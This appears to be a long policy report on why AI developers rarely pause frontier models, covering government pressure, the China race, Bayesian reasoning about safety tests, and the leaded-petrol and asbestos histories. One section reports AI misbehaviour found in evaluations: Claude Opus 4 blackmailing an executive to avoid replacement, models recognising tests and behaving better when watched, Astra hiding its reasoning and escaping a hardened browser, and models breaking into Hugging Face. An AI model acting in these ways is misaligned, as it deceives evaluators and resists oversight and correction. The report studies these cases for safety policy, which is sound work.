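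State pressure can even slow a Chinese developer down. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI companies, to train on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The attempt failed and delayed its next model. Beijing wanted to depend less on American suppliers and was not acting out of concern for safety.

Europe has no developer at the frontier, so its governments push companies to catch up. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most general AI models, partly to protect young companies such as France's Mistral. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law proposed in November 2025, postpones the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses,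 such as hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission justified the package largely on competitiveness grounds.

Those delays matter little for the most dangerous models, because the Commission left the separate duties on makers of general-purpose models in place.

### Has any government asked a developer not to halt?

No government appears to be on record asking an AI developer to call off a halt. WPXI's report on Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining mentions no objection from the White House, although Trump had spent the autumn arguing against a slowdown.

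Governments have defended hazardous industries before, as Canada did with its asbestos exports. A private government request to an AI company could easily stay secret, since neither side would gain from publishing it. Hegseth's threat in February is the closest known case of such pressure, but its purpose was to remove limits on use. No one has tested whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to train or release a model.

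### Pressure to stop

The European Commission has the broadest legal power to stop a frontier model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order the company to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion, based on its annualized third-quarter revenue.

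These powers are much weaker before release. The Act generally exempts research and development on a model that is not yet on the market, so the Commission would struggle to stop a training run or the internal deployment of a model that the company never sells. A developer could also respond to an order by leaving the European market and selling the model elsewhere.

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes both states' laws, along with Illinois's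 SB 315, as transparency laws. They can make a warning sign public without requiring anyone to act on it.

The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document describes four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unauthorised hacking
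- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. It also does not commit any company to halt. A board committee could order a halt to fix a problem, but the company would still choose the committee and hire the auditor.

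*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text allows for later laws based on the same steps, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The administration added deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then. These commitments are more specific than the September text, and outsiders will at least be able to see whether the companies miss a date.

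Washington and Beijing have also begun to talk. Around the time of Xi's visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could alert one government to a danger the other had found, but it wouldn't require either to stop anything.

Amodei has asked for stronger federal powers. In June 2026 he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed letting the government block a model's release after independent testing, with protection against political favouritism. By 30 November he wanted lawmakers to let the government block training as well, when a model passes a set level of capability without matching progress on safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, similar to Anthropic's voluntary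 14-day one.

The Pentagon dispute shows why the protection against favouritism matters. An administration that disliked a company's politics could use a safety power to punish it, and developers would then have reason to hide warning signs from the government. Independent testing and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but the model might stay in use during the tests and appeals.

Congress had passed no such law by the start of December. Public concern and Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Lawmakers were negotiating whether to add tighter export controls on AI chips to a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year.

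### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

The main argument against all these measures is that China would overtake a country that slowed down. Trump has used it to argue for lighter rules. The argument depends on the size of the American lead, and estimates vary. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The Chinese investor Kai-Fu Lee told Reuters in March 2025 that the gap had narrowed to about three months in some core technologies.

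A six-week halt, as long as Anthropic's, would use up 12–23% of a lead of six to twelve months, or nearly half of a three-month lead. Even on the smallest estimate, one such halt would not erase the lead, though several in a row could. These estimates mostly compare models that companies have released or described, so the real lead could be larger if American companies are holding back stronger models, or smaller if Chinese companies are.

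The argument about China is much weaker against a unilateral halt. Suppose the leading American company is nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer and two months ahead of a second American company (invented figures). If the leader stops and everyone else continues at the same pace, the American lead falls from nine months to seven and stays there however long the halt lasts. The company loses its lead mainly to its American rival. China becomes a serious objection only when all the leading American companies slow down together, which is what Amodei wants.

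Even then, each month of delay might shrink the lead by less than a month. On 8 September US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models. Developers can train their own models on such output, a method called distillation. If Chinese companies depend on distillation, they would also progress more slowly when American companies stopped releasing better models, though they could still copy older models and do their own research.

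If Chinese spies stole a model's weights, China would immediately close the gap between that model and its own best. One of Anthropic's main reasons for delaying pretraining was to improve the security of its weights. Rushing to train a poorly protected model could therefore help China more than waiting six weeks.

It is also uncertain how much a lead matters. If recursive self-improvement gives the first country to achieve it a permanent advantage, a few months could be decisive, and Bessent's warning would be close to the truth. Researchers at METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that pace, a six-week halt gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week halt would have a year earlier, but the dangers also arrive sooner.

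Amodei wants to widen the lead over China and use some of it for safety work. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad and make distillation harder. Aditya Sinha, a columnist in The New Indian Express, objects that this plan assumes China will never stop voluntarily and does little to change its mind. If Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back, it has more reason to race.

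Sinha also doubts that the two countries could check each other's promises. Satellites could count the missiles that arms-control treaties capped, but from outside a data centre, training a new model looks the same as running an existing one to answer customers' questions. A joint pause would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside data centres in both countries.

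## Why does doubt about the evidence favour carrying on?

The pressures described so far would act even on a developer that knew exactly how dangerous its model was. But developers can only estimate the probability of harm in the halting rule. Doubt about that estimate tends to help those who want to continue, though in principle it could favour either side. The burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants to stop, people check unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones, and those who judge the evidence often gain from continuing.

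### How much does one failed test prove?

Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones (all invented numbers). Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 196 of the 980 safe models. Of the 212 flagged models, 16 are dangerous, so one flag raises the chance of danger from 2% to about 7.5%. The same calculation, known as Bayes' rule, gives the chance after further tests, provided the tests' errors are independent.

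| Test results so far | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One pass | 0.5% |
| One flag | 7.5% |
| One flag and one pass | 2% |
| Two flags | 25% |
| Three flags | 57% |
| Five flags | 95% |

After one flag, an executive who says the model is "probably safe" is right, but halting may still have the lower expected cost. In the earlier example, with a $2 billion halt and a $50 billion accident, the developer's threshold for halting was a 4% chance of an accident. If a dangerous model is certain to cause the accident, a flagged model's risk is well above that threshold. Society's threshold was 0.2%, and even a model that has passed the test once has a higher risk than that.

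The number of flags needed to justify a halt therefore depends on the standard of proof. Those who want to stop need three flags if they must show that the model is more likely dangerous than not, and five if they must be 95% certain. Meanwhile the company continues training or selling the model. Because continuing is already the plan, only those who propose a halt have to prove their case.

Some industries have deliberately relied on doubt to keep selling their products. Robert Kehoe, the American lead industry's leading medical adviser, insisted on proof of harm before companies gave up leaded petrol. In a 1969 memo, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." It only had to keep the safety of cigarettes in question, not prove them safe. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has planned anything similar, and doubt about frontier models is mostly genuine.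 But under a rule that requires proof before a halt, genuine doubt delays the halt just as effectively as manufactured doubt.

### Checking bad news twice

A developer that gets a flag will naturally want to repeat the test. But if it repeats only flagged tests and accepts the first pass, more dangerous models get through. In the example, a single test misses 20% of them. With one retry after a flag, 36% get through, and with two retries, 49%. A flag followed by a pass leaves the chance that the model is dangerous at 2%, where it started, but the developer may dismiss the flag as an error, count only the pass, and estimate the chance at 0.5%.

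Peter Ditto and David Lopez observed this habit in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They gave students a strip of paper to test their saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who believed an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited longer for it to change, and repeated the test more often, than students who believed it meant they were healthy.

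People also seek explanations for bad results that they wouldn't seek for good ones. When patients taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients taking naproxen, the company suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. An explanation like that can be reasonable and still get less scrutiny than it deserves, because the people assessing it hope it is true.

### Judges with a stake in the verdict

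Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, measured how much people's interests affect their reading of the same evidence. They paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students read the same 27 pages about the case, then predicted what a judge had awarded after reading them. Students received a reward for accurate predictions.

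Among pairs with no special instructions, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants'. The judge had awarded $30,560. About 35% of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour, even though every five minutes of delay cost each student $5,000 in imaginary legal fees.

The other pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before making a prediction. Their predictions differed by only $4,676, and 4% failed to settle. In earlier studies, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

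*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes self-serving bias to people evaluating evidence selectively. In one experiment it reviews, people who learned which side they were on only after reading the case were much less biased than people who knew beforehand. This suggests that a developer should have someone read the test results before learning whether the company needs the model to pass.

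The participants were students playing for a course grade, but professionals show similar effects. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, psychologists who believed the prosecution had hired them gave criminal defendants higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had, although the case facts were the same.

The best evidence about companies comes from medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, has repeatedly compared drug and device trials paid for by manufacturers with other trials. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the 2017 edition of its review, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and reached results much like those of earlier reviews. The 2012 edition, which combined 48 studies, found that industry-funded research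 was 1.32 times as likely as other research to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies were positive, 66 out of 100 industry-funded studies would be.

Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a similar review of surgery, notes that the 2012 edition found no difference in the risk of bias. One possible explanation was that industry-funded papers drew conclusions their data did not justify. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. The pattern isn't universal, since six of eleven earlier studies of surgical research found no link with funding.

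Research on drinks shows a starker difference, but from far fewer studies. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, reports that none of 16 intervention studies funded entirely by the drinks industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of 19 others.

AI developers likewise test their own products. Anthropic ran most of the tests of its Mythos 5 model itself, though it also gave outside evaluators access. Under its July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, a standard the chief executive, a founder with a large stake, could not meet. The policy requires outside review only in certain cases, and the reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot overrule the decision.

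### When a model notices the test

Frontier models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Anthropic's draft prospectus called this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested its Claude Opus 4 model in a fictional office where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in about 7% of the runs where its reasoning treated the situation as a test.

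Suppose that in the invented example a dangerous model notices the test half the time and then behaves perfectly. The test now flags only 40% of dangerous models. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 2% to 1.5%, instead of 0.5%. A flag is also weaker evidence, because the test still flags just as many safe models. It raises the chance to 3.9%, slightly below the developer's 4% threshold. The developer therefore continues after a flag that would have led it to halt with the better test, even though it has learned nothing reassuring about the model.

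Good test results for OpenAI's Astra are hard to interpret. OpenAI set up "honeypots", which tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56% of these tests and that Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the honeypots. Rodriguez says that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A worse-behaved model could have got the same perfect score by recognising the honeypots.

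Developers also blame bad results on artificial test conditions, and sometimes they are right. The blackmail scenario left the model few other ways to reach its goal, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. But an artificial test can still involve real danger. OpenAI's models broke into a real company, Hugging Face, while they were taking a test.

The best response to this kind of doubt is to test it. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, possibly only because it had seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. These results strengthened the evidence of danger, though the check could have weakened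 it.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

A precautionary trigger is a rule that requires action when a developer cannot rule out a danger. OpenAI followed one on 7 August 2026, when it paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security standards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached its conclusion about the model only the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and tightened protection of the model's weights.

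The proof came 25 days later, after Astra had built a chain of attacks that broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the model would have spent those 25 days under weaker controls. The precaution was also limited, since work that met the new standards continued and OpenAI gave priority to safety research when moving paused work into the more secure environments.

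Anthropic applied both kinds of rule to Mythos 5 in June 2026. Its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The company said it was hard to be fully confident whether the model had crossed this threshold. Because it had no "compelling evidence to the contrary", it treated the model as having crossed it and applied the required safeguards.

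The higher threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of it, though it was "near the border". The strongest evidence of danger came from an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three with specialists in plant disease. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

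On the other side, Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, along with its experience that AI models do worse in real work than in tests. It also listed as a limitation that it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. The results could have pointed either way, but under a rule that requires proof of danger before halting, their absence favours continuing.

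Anthropic responded to the doubt by adding filters to the public version of the model, Fable 5, to restrict advanced biological research, and by offering the unrestricted capabilities only to vetted users. It acknowledged that a determined state attacker could still have a significant chance of obtaining those capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. In September, it judged, "with some uncertainty", that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was also below the higher threshold.

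The company had also rewritten that threshold on 26 May, shortly before it assessed Mythos 5. The earlier wording, in Anthropic's April policy, covered models that could "significantly help" attackers cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording sets a stricter test of capability, requiring a model to replace scarce experts, but lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat better, and it's unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. But a developer that can redefine a threshold shortly before applying it has more room for motivated judgement, even if the revision was honest.

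Precautionary triggers still depend on judgement, since someone must decide when a danger has been ruled out. Anthropic (2026) said in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It decided that its Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold, but still published a sabotage risk report, which the rules required only for models that had.

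### The case for scepticism

Acting on every doubt is expensive. In the invented example, a developer that halts at the first flag stops 212 out of 1,000 models, and 196 of those are safe. At $2 billion each, the halts cost $424 billion and prevent 16 accidents that would have cost the developer $800 billion in total, a net gain of $376 billion. If it halts only after two flags, it stops about 52 models, spends $104 billion and prevents about 13 accidents that would have cost it $640 billion, a net gain of $536 billion. The developer is therefore right to want a second test, as long as no harm occurs while it waits.

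Society would still choose to halt at the first flag, because each accident costs it $1 trillion. Halting then is worth about $15.6 trillion to society, compared with $12.7 trillion for waiting. A short pause during the second test would suit both society and the developer, since it costs far less than a full halt and keeps the model from doing harm during the test.

False alarms also do harm that is harder to measure. When more than nine in ten alarms turn out to be false, staff may stop taking them seriously. Customers suffer too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems against attack.

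Some people also suspect that AI companies' warnings are marketing, since a model frightening enough to restrict must also be powerful. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, said the companies' calls for caution seemed designed to win over investors before going public. He added that the largest developers could squeeze out smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest choice. Chinese internet users quoted by 刘 asked what evidence outsiders had that OpenAI really strengthened its security during the August pause.

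These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show that the warnings are false. A company has little to gain commercially from admitting that it can't fully assess its own models or that its agents broke into other organisations. It can also benefit from exaggerating a model's power in public while underestimating its danger when deciding whether to release it. Tests by people with no stake in the company would help with both problems.

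## Why did leaded petrol and asbestos stay on sale for decades?

AI developers have had only a few years to respond to serious warning signs, but companies sold leaded petrol and asbestos for decades after such signs appeared, so their history shows how similar pressures work over a long period. Doctors knew that lead was poisonous centuries before it was added to petrol, and a British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Yet drivers in Algeria could buy leaded petrol until 2021, and mines still produce more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year.

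### Why General Motors chose lead

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) trailed Ford in car sales and wanted to compete by offering more powerful engines. These engines were prone to knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. On 9 December 1921, researchers at GM's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried a fuel containing tetraethyl lead, and the test engine immediately ran more quietly and produced more power, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*.

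GM already knew of another way to prevent engine knock. Two months earlier Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind the discovery, had driven a car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol. He told the engineers that alcohol burned cleanly and prevented knock, and that farm waste could supply enough for every American vehicle, though at two dollars a gallon. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, say alternatives such as alcohol would probably have been much less profitable for GM and its partners. In 1924 GM, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents on using tetraethyl lead in petrol.

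Once GM had invested in the lead additive, Midgley and his boss, Charles Kettering, denied that any alternative existed. A US Department of Commerce report from May 1925 showed that about two dozen countries routinely used other additives, mostly alcohol, but the department did not release it.

Scientists had warned about the lead additive before it went on sale in February 1923. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. One of the service's directors opposed an investigation, arguing that it might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that no one had collected experimental data but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

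GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust fumes on animals. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces how the contract changed. The first version, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the bureau had to submit manuscripts to the company for comment, and in August Ethyl gained the right to approve them. The bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" in their own letters, in case the press obtained them.

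### Deaths at Bayway and the halt of 1925

In late October 1924, five workers died within days at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, where they were processing the petrol additive tetraethyl lead. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning, so more than 80% of the unit's 49 people had been killed or seriously harmed. Reporters then uncovered deaths at the Dayton laboratory and at a DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, where more than 300 workers had been poisoned. Workers called the Deepwater plant the "House of the Butterflies" because so many of them saw insects that weren't there. A speaker at a public conference the following year put the death toll at 11, but Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* counts at least 17.

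The companies blamed the deaths at Bayway on careless workers. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published preliminary findings that cleared the fuel itself. Cecil Drinker of Harvard called the work inadequate, and critics objected that GM had paid for it. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol.

The Surgeon General called the conference for 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales nationwide. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) dates the suspension to 5 May, two weeks before the conference, while Rosner and Markowitz say Ethyl announced it at the end of the meeting. Rosner and Markowitz treat it as a victory for the fuel's opponents, and Nriagu as a "masterful public relations exercise". Both interpretations could be right, since Ethyl had already lost some of its biggest markets to local bans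 and needed an official verdict to win them back.

Ethyl owned the patents, so its halt took the product off the market everywhere. No rival could sell the same additive, so r in the halting rule was close to 1. An AI developer that halts alone does not have this control over the market. Ethyl's halt still failed to protect the public because of what happened next.

### What the review tested

The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts, pay them only from public funds and get their findings by 1 January 1926. The experts had about seven months, and they examined 252 men in Dayton, Cincinnati and two factories.

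| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Drivers who had used leaded petrol for two years | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

The committee concluded in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. It had compared men who handled leaded petrol with men who did not, which was a reasonable way to look for poisoning among workers. But only 134 of the men had been exposed to the fuel. If it made one exposed person in 100 recognisably ill (an invented rate), the chance of finding no cases among 134 would be 0.99 to the power of 134, or about 26%. At one in 1,000, the chance would be 87%, yet that rate would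 mean 100,000 cases in an exposed population of 100 million.

A larger study of the same kind would have missed other harms. Every subject was a working adult, although children later turned out to be the most vulnerable. No subject had been exposed for more than about two years, but lead builds up in the body over much longer periods. Few cars used the fuel in 1925, so no one could measure the effects of nearly all cars using it. The committee also had no way to detect a small loss of intelligence, which a doctor could not have noticed by examining one person.

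The members knew much of this. They warned that wider use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us", and that even the slight storage of lead they had observed might eventually cause chronic disease. They urged Congress to pay for continued research under the Surgeon General. One member, the Yale public health professor C.-E. A. Winslow, also recommended continuing the search for alternatives, but the final report left this out.

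Ethyl resumed sales in June 1926. The Public Health Service recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of additive per gallon, and Ethyl agreed, so the government did not have to write binding rules. The public research never took place, and for the next 40 years GM and Ethyl conducted and paid for all the studies of tetraethyl lead.

### Kehoe's standard of proof

Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom GM had hired in 1924 to investigate the dangers in its plants, directed much of that research. At the 1925 conference he promised that if anyone showed "an actual hazard" from the fuel, the company would stop distributing it at once. Until then, he said, the industry should not give up such a useful product "on the basis of opinion".

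Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted the opposite rule, that no one could sell such a substance until it was proved harmless. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Most of the health officials present sided with Kehoe because they thought it unfair to ban a useful product without proof of harm.

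Kehoe's offer carried little risk for Ethyl. Nriagu cites the historian Alan Loeb, who pointed out that the company could go on selling the fuel if it was safe, and that if it was harmful, proving so would take many years. Ethyl also controlled most of the research that could supply the proof. The lead industry built Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, apart from $1 a year from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director.

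His methods made the harm harder to find. He compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that its presence was normal. His critics objected that everyone there had breathed the fumes. He then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City, found lead in them too, and took this as evidence that lead was a natural part of the human body. Neither study had an unexposed group for comparison, because everyone he tested had already absorbed lead from pots, food and air.

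Some of the industry's supporters were less certain in private. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* endorsing claims of "complete safety". In a letter to a Public Health Service colleague, he agreed with an expert who wanted to end the public's use of lead, but he feared that human progress couldn't continue under such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations". American officials now make a similar argument about AI and China.

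### Patterson's measurements and the end of leaded petrol

The strongest challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had dated the Earth by measuring lead in rocks and had to keep modern lead out of his samples. Caltech's *Getting Lead Out* describes his September 1965 paper, in which he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air contained more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much, and Kehoe considered 100 micrograms safe.

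Patterson's measurements removed Kehoe's main reason for thinking that people weren't ill, although they did not directly prove illness. A level of lead could no longer count as natural just because everyone shared it. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. After Patterson refused research money from Ethyl, the Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him, and the American Petroleum Institute ended its own.

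GM had less reason to defend the lead additive after it sold Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to meet the new Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so GM now needed unleaded fuel.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that lead would return if engineers found a substitute for platinum, and in 1973 it ordered a gradual reduction on health grounds. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1976, ruling that the Clean Air Act let regulators act before harm occurred. Henderson had asked for a similar rule in 1925. As refiners halved their use of lead between 1976 and 1980, the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Herbert Needleman's 1979 study, made possible by new public funding, linked higher lead levels in children's milk teeth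 to lower intelligence scores.

The additive's makers kept selling it to poorer countries after the American phase-out, as Jamie Lincoln Kitman's investigation *The Secret History of Lead* (2000) revealed. The Nation checked the article against his footnotes but did not print them, so his claims are harder to trace than those of the historians. As late as 1995 the British manufacturer Associated Octel described lead as "a naturally occurring toxin, as are alcohol, sugar and salt", a statement that the Oxford Lead Symposium included in a list of industry denials. Octel's successor, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing Iraqi officials who bought the additive.

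Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol in cars prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben calculated that childhood lead exposure, much of it from petrol, had lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. Estimates of deaths from all sources of lead range from about 900,000 worldwide in 2019 to 5.5 million from heart disease alone. Kehoe's rule required proof of harm in 1925, and researchers still disagree about how large the harm is.

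### Early reports on asbestos

Asbestos is a group of heat-resistant fibrous minerals useful for insulation, brakes and fireproofing. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that workers who breathed the dust were suffering lung damage and that its particles were sharp and jagged under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg say officials never refuted such reports but "simply ignored" them (*Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*).

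In 1899 Montague Murray, a London doctor, treated a man of 33 who said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in one room of an asbestos factory. No one checked the claim. Murray told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories were now taking more trouble to control dust, so asbestos disease was less likely, and the inquiry left it off its list of industrial diseases. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

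The first proper health study of asbestos workers came in 1930. E. R. A. Merewether, a government medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 workers. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The disease affected 66% of those with at least 20 years in the industry and none of those with less than four. The true rate was probably higher, because the inspectors examined only current employees and missed those who had left because of illness.

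Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations the following year, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process. Insulation workers and other users, who often breathed more dust, had no protection. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

Asbestos disease usually appeared decades after exposure. When researchers showed that past conditions had been deadly, manufacturers could reply that factories had since become cleaner, and no one could disprove this for another 20 years or more. This gap, which Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna", helped companies keep selling asbestos even when the evidence of past harm was beyond dispute.

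### What the asbestos companies withheld

American manufacturers also tried to keep the evidence from spreading. In 1935 the editor of a trade magazine asked to publish an article on asbestosis. Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, discussed the request by letter with Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos company. Simpson wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and Brown agreed that the disease should receive as little publicity as possible. Lawyers for sick workers obtained the letters in the 1970s and used them as important evidence that the companies had known of the danger.

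In 1936 several asbestos manufacturers began paying for animal research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they would own the results and decide whether to publish them. Its director, Leroy Gardner, told them in 1943 that nine of 11 mice in one experiment had developed lung tumours. The experiment was too small and poorly controlled to settle whether asbestos caused cancer, and Gardner wanted to do a better one, but he died in 1946. The sponsors had the cancer findings removed before the laboratory published its work in 1951.

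Turner Brothers, Britain's largest asbestos manufacturer, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. He found that those with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the results, but Doll published them in 1955. Unlike in the Saranac case, the company had no contract giving it control over publication.

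### Selikoff, the lawsuits and the bans

In 1964 the American doctor Irving Selikoff showed how dangerous asbestos was to the people who used it, as well as to those who made it. A manufacturer had refused him access to its records, so he used a trade union's. Of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and lung cancer was seven times as common as normal. Some had mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is nearly always caused by asbestos. Researchers in South Africa and London had also found it in people who had only lived near mines or factories.

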